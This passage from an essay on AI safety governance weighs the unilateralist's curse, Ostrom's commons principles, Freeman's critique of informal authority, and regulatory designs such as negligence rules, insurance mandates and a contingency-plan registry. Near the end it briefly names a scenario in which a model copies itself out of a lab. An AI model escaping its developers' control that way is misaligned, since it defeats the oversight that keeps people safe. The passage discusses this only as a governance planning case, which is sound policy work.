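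People can also let the group decide and go along with the result even if they disagree. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources. They kept to the agreement until the Asilomar conference the following February settled on safety guidelines.

Bostrom and colleagues themselves raise the main objection, that much of what people now regard as progress came from individuals who defied their peers. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of American policy in Vietnam, although most others with access would presumably have voted against it. One possible reply is that people remember the successful rebels and forget the harmful ones. Bostrom and colleagues also suggest that the imagined vote could include outsiders, who might have supported Ellsberg. That helps with political secrets, but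 outsiders would find it hard to judge a technical danger that nobody can explain to them in detail.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an online essay, objects that people already face strong pressure to conform, including loyalty to friends and the threat of lawsuits or lost funding. This is a good point about AI companies, where an employee who reveals a hidden danger may be risking a career. The essay also argues that in fields such as weapons technology, people already understand the potential harms and well-meaning individuals are a minor factor. That is less convincing for AI, because Anthropic and the US government disagreed about whether the Amazon jailbreak was dangerous at all.

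In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (2016), Armstrong accepts the theory but thinks existing institutions often deal with the problem. For example, a chemist who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should pass it on, because later trials are meant to catch the dangers. The curse matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and Armstrong thinks future AI involves all three.

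His argument suggests a narrower principle, that conformity makes sense for acts nobody can undo, such as publishing the design of a virus, but much less sense for telling the public that a model can produce such designs. One reader of the online essay put a similar idea as "Think unilaterally, act multilaterally."

### How the cases measure up to Ostrom's conditions

Elinor Ostrom, who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, studied how communities manage fisheries, forests and irrigation systems without exhausting them. In *Polycentric Governance of Complex Economic Systems*, she recalls looking for specific rules that successful communities had in common, and giving up. She found eight broader conditions instead. Members know who belongs and what the resource includes, contribute in proportion to how much they benefit, and help to make the rules. They have monitors, penalties that start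 low and increase, and a quick, cheap way to settle disputes. The government lets them organise themselves, and large systems have several layers of organisation.

*A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás, 2010) tested these conditions on 77 cases. A case supported a condition if the community met it and succeeded, or did not meet it and failed. Monitors who answered to the users had the best support, in 35 of the 38 cases with enough information. Clear membership had support in 53 of 63 cases, low-cost dispute settlement in 32 of 42, and graduated penalties in 25 of 36. These are correlations, and the causation can run the other way. One study of Indian forests found that villages were more likely to hire guards when their forest was already in poor condition.

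A maintainer's attention is in some ways like a fishery, because each report uses some of it up. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which applies Ostrom's ideas to shared AI resources, relies on the distinction between a commons with rules and open access, where anyone can take as much as they want. The kernel's security list had rules, but in practice anyone with an AI tool could use as much of the maintainers' time as they liked.

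The Frontier Model Forum and a private embargo list both have clear membership, but they leave out people who need the information. Some critics in Cox and colleagues' review thought Ostrom's boundaries were too rigid and that access could vary by degree. The kernel project now varies access in a similar way, letting newcomers send one report but requiring approval before they send more.

Monitoring varies more. Project Zero publishes its deadlines and vendors' response times, so anyone can check them. ARC Prize also checks results, but the labs and researchers who depend on its verdicts did not choose it. Nobody outside the Frontier Model Forum can count the warnings its members share. This is a more serious weakness than the lack of fines, because accountable monitors have the strongest support in Cox and colleagues' data.

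In some of the cases, penalties increase in steps. ARC Prize can remove a score before it bans anyone, but Project Zero's main penalty is the same for a first offence as for a tenth. When a secret must never get out, a mild penalty for the first leak comes too late. Graduated penalties can still work for smaller lapses that come before a leak, such as poor security or a late incident report.

The cases most lack an easy way to settle disputes. Someone who finds a jailbreak and disagrees with the lab about its severity has no neutral person to ask, and Cohere's researchers had to make their case about Chatbot Arena in a public paper. Inspect Evals lets people appeal a rejection, but the stakes there are low.

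Ostrom's experiments also show how well people can govern themselves. In groups of eight, participants repeatedly divided tokens between an investment with a fixed return and a shared resource that paid less when they overused it. When they could not talk, they overused it even more than a theory of pure self-interest predicted. Talking face to face raised their earnings considerably, although nobody could enforce a promise. Groups that talked and chose their own system of fines earned 90% of the maximum, net of fines.

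Cooperation from 90% of people is an excellent result for a forest or a bug tracker, but it isn't enough to protect a secret, which is out once anyone leaks it.

### Freeman and the hidden authority

In *The Tyranny of Structurelessness*, Jo Freeman (1972) criticised the American women's liberation movement for favouring groups without leaders or formal rules. She argued that every lasting group develops a structure. If the structure is informal, decisions fall to a circle of friends who talk to one another anyway. Other members don't know how the circle makes its decisions, and they can't take away its power because nobody granted it.

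The Spectre and Meltdown embargo fits this description well. The chip makers decided who would learn about the flaws, and OpenBSD's developers had no rule to appeal to. Funding can give similar power, as CISA's contract for the CVE numbering system showed. A lab that grades jailbreaks by private criteria also has power that the people who find them cannot easily challenge.

The argument fits other cases less well. Torvalds openly leads the kernel project, and ARC Prize publishes its testing policy. Open-source users can also leave and take the code with them, whereas a researcher unhappy with how a lab handles reports cannot take the model. "No authority" can therefore mean either open leadership that people are free to abandon, to which Freeman's criticism hardly applies, or a hidden gatekeeper they have to deal with.

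Freeman thought unstructured groups could work if the task was narrow, the members were few and similar, they communicated constantly, and nobody was indispensable. The 16 people who met about Kaminsky's DNS flaw came close to meeting these conditions, since they had one bug to fix and similar expertise. AI safety work as a whole does not come close, because its tasks and members vary widely and it often depends on a few people, such as the 50 who made most of the attacks in the Arena competition.

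Freeman's remedies include choosing people for specific jobs, making them answer to those who chose them, rotating the jobs and spreading information widely. These could improve how a benchmark or an evaluation tool is run. They work poorly for dangerous secrets, because rotating jobs and spreading information both increase the number of people who know them. Some critics, including Cathy Levine, objected more broadly that formal structure was a return to stifling bureaucracy, according to the introduction to a 1984 reprint of Freeman's essay.

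### The case for binding authority

A law can strengthen the weakest link, which goodwill often cannot do. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) explains that leading AI companies probably face both free riding and the unilateralist's curse. Companies free ride on one another's precautions if they are selfish, but the curse affects even altruistic companies, so better intentions would help only with the free riding.

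The form of the law matters too. Varian considers strict liability, under which one party compensates the other for any failure. The liable party takes care, but the other has no reason to because it is certain of compensation. A weakest-link system needs care from both. A negligence rule works better. A court sets a standard of due care, and only those who fall below it pay. The standard also gives everyone the same level of care to aim for.

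Uncertainty about the danger strengthens the case. In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha cites experiments in which people had to contribute enough to avoid a simulated climate catastrophe. When they did not know how much was enough, cooperation collapsed, even among people who wanted to cooperate and understood the stakes. Each doubted that the others would do their part. Nobody knows how capable an AI system has to be before it could cause a catastrophe, so labs that all favour caution could fail to cooperate for the same reason.

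### The case against relying on a central body

International agreements usually take a long time to negotiate, and AI models change every few months. Regulators can act faster, as EASA did when it grounded affected A320s within a month of the JetBlue incident, but EASA already had legal powers, a list of the aircraft and a known repair. A new AI regulator might have none of these when it first needed them.

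A regulator can also come to serve the companies it oversees, especially if they employ most of the experts. A security agency has its own interests, as the cryptography episode showed. Moving power from labs to a government doesn't remove the problem Freeman described, although courts and elections give outsiders more ways to object.

Central arrangements can also fail all at once. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives the example of the 2023 presidential order on reporting safety information, which lapsed for every company when the president changed. Similarly, if all labs have to pass one official test and the test misses a danger, they all miss it. Several independent testers using different methods would have a better chance of catching it.

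Weak enforcement can make things worse. Ostrom describes an experiment in ten Colombian villages, where people decided how much to take from an imaginary forest. People in five villages could discuss their decisions, while those in the other five had an outside rule that set the ideal limit, with a one-in-16 chance of inspection each round. The villagers with the rule took more than those who could talk. An AI law with few inspectors might likewise lead people to weigh their chances of getting caught instead of feeling a shared responsibility.

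A central body that knows a secret can also leak it. If each person who knows the secret has a 2% chance of leaking it, cutting their number from 20 to five reduces the risk of a leak from 33% to about 10%. An authority can lower the risk by limiting access, but it may raise the risk if it collects every lab's dangerous findings and shows them to its own staff.

*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), a review of research on AI safety and AI ethics, found that papers on competitive races largely agree that competition undermines safety. They disagree mainly about whether anyone can make cooperation between developers and states credible and enforceable.

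### Laws that set the duty and leave the method open

Some designs combine the two approaches. A negligence rule requires due care, and courts can look to good professional practice to decide what that means. The method can then change without a new law, provided the profession's own standards are high enough.

Insurance can work in a similar way. The law requires a company to buy insurance, and the insurer decides which precautions to demand and how much to charge careless customers. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* suggests that a mandate could even raise AI companies' profits by preventing the kind of accident that turned the public against nuclear power. It also considers making the whole industry liable for losses beyond the insured amount, which would give each company a direct interest in its rivals' safety. However, insurers have little data on frontier risks, and a payout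 could not undo the worst accidents.

Mengesha proposes a public registry of plans for when prevention fails. An independent panel with changing members would write scenarios, such as a model copying itself out of a lab without becoming more capable. Labs, cloud companies, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would then each file a plan stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The authority would look for gaps and conflicts between the plans. The public might see the scenarios, but access to the plans would be more limited.

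Good plans could earn a company lighter regulation or access to government contracts. A company could also post a bond that it would lose if it failed to act as promised. Mengesha expects resistance, because vague commitments leave companies room to bargain with regulators and rivals. Badly chosen triggers would also cause repeated false alarms, which would create pressure to relax the standards.

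A registry would directly address the doubt that ruined cooperation in the climate experiments, because each company could see what the others had promised. Varian's model suggests that this would help only up to a point. When participants in a weakest-link system act at the same time, they can all settle for very little effort because each expects little from the rest. When they act in turn and can see what the others have done, they avoid this outcome, but they still do no more than the least willing participant would choose. Raising effort further takes a legal minimum, and for frontier AI the least willing participant may be in a country where the law does not apply.
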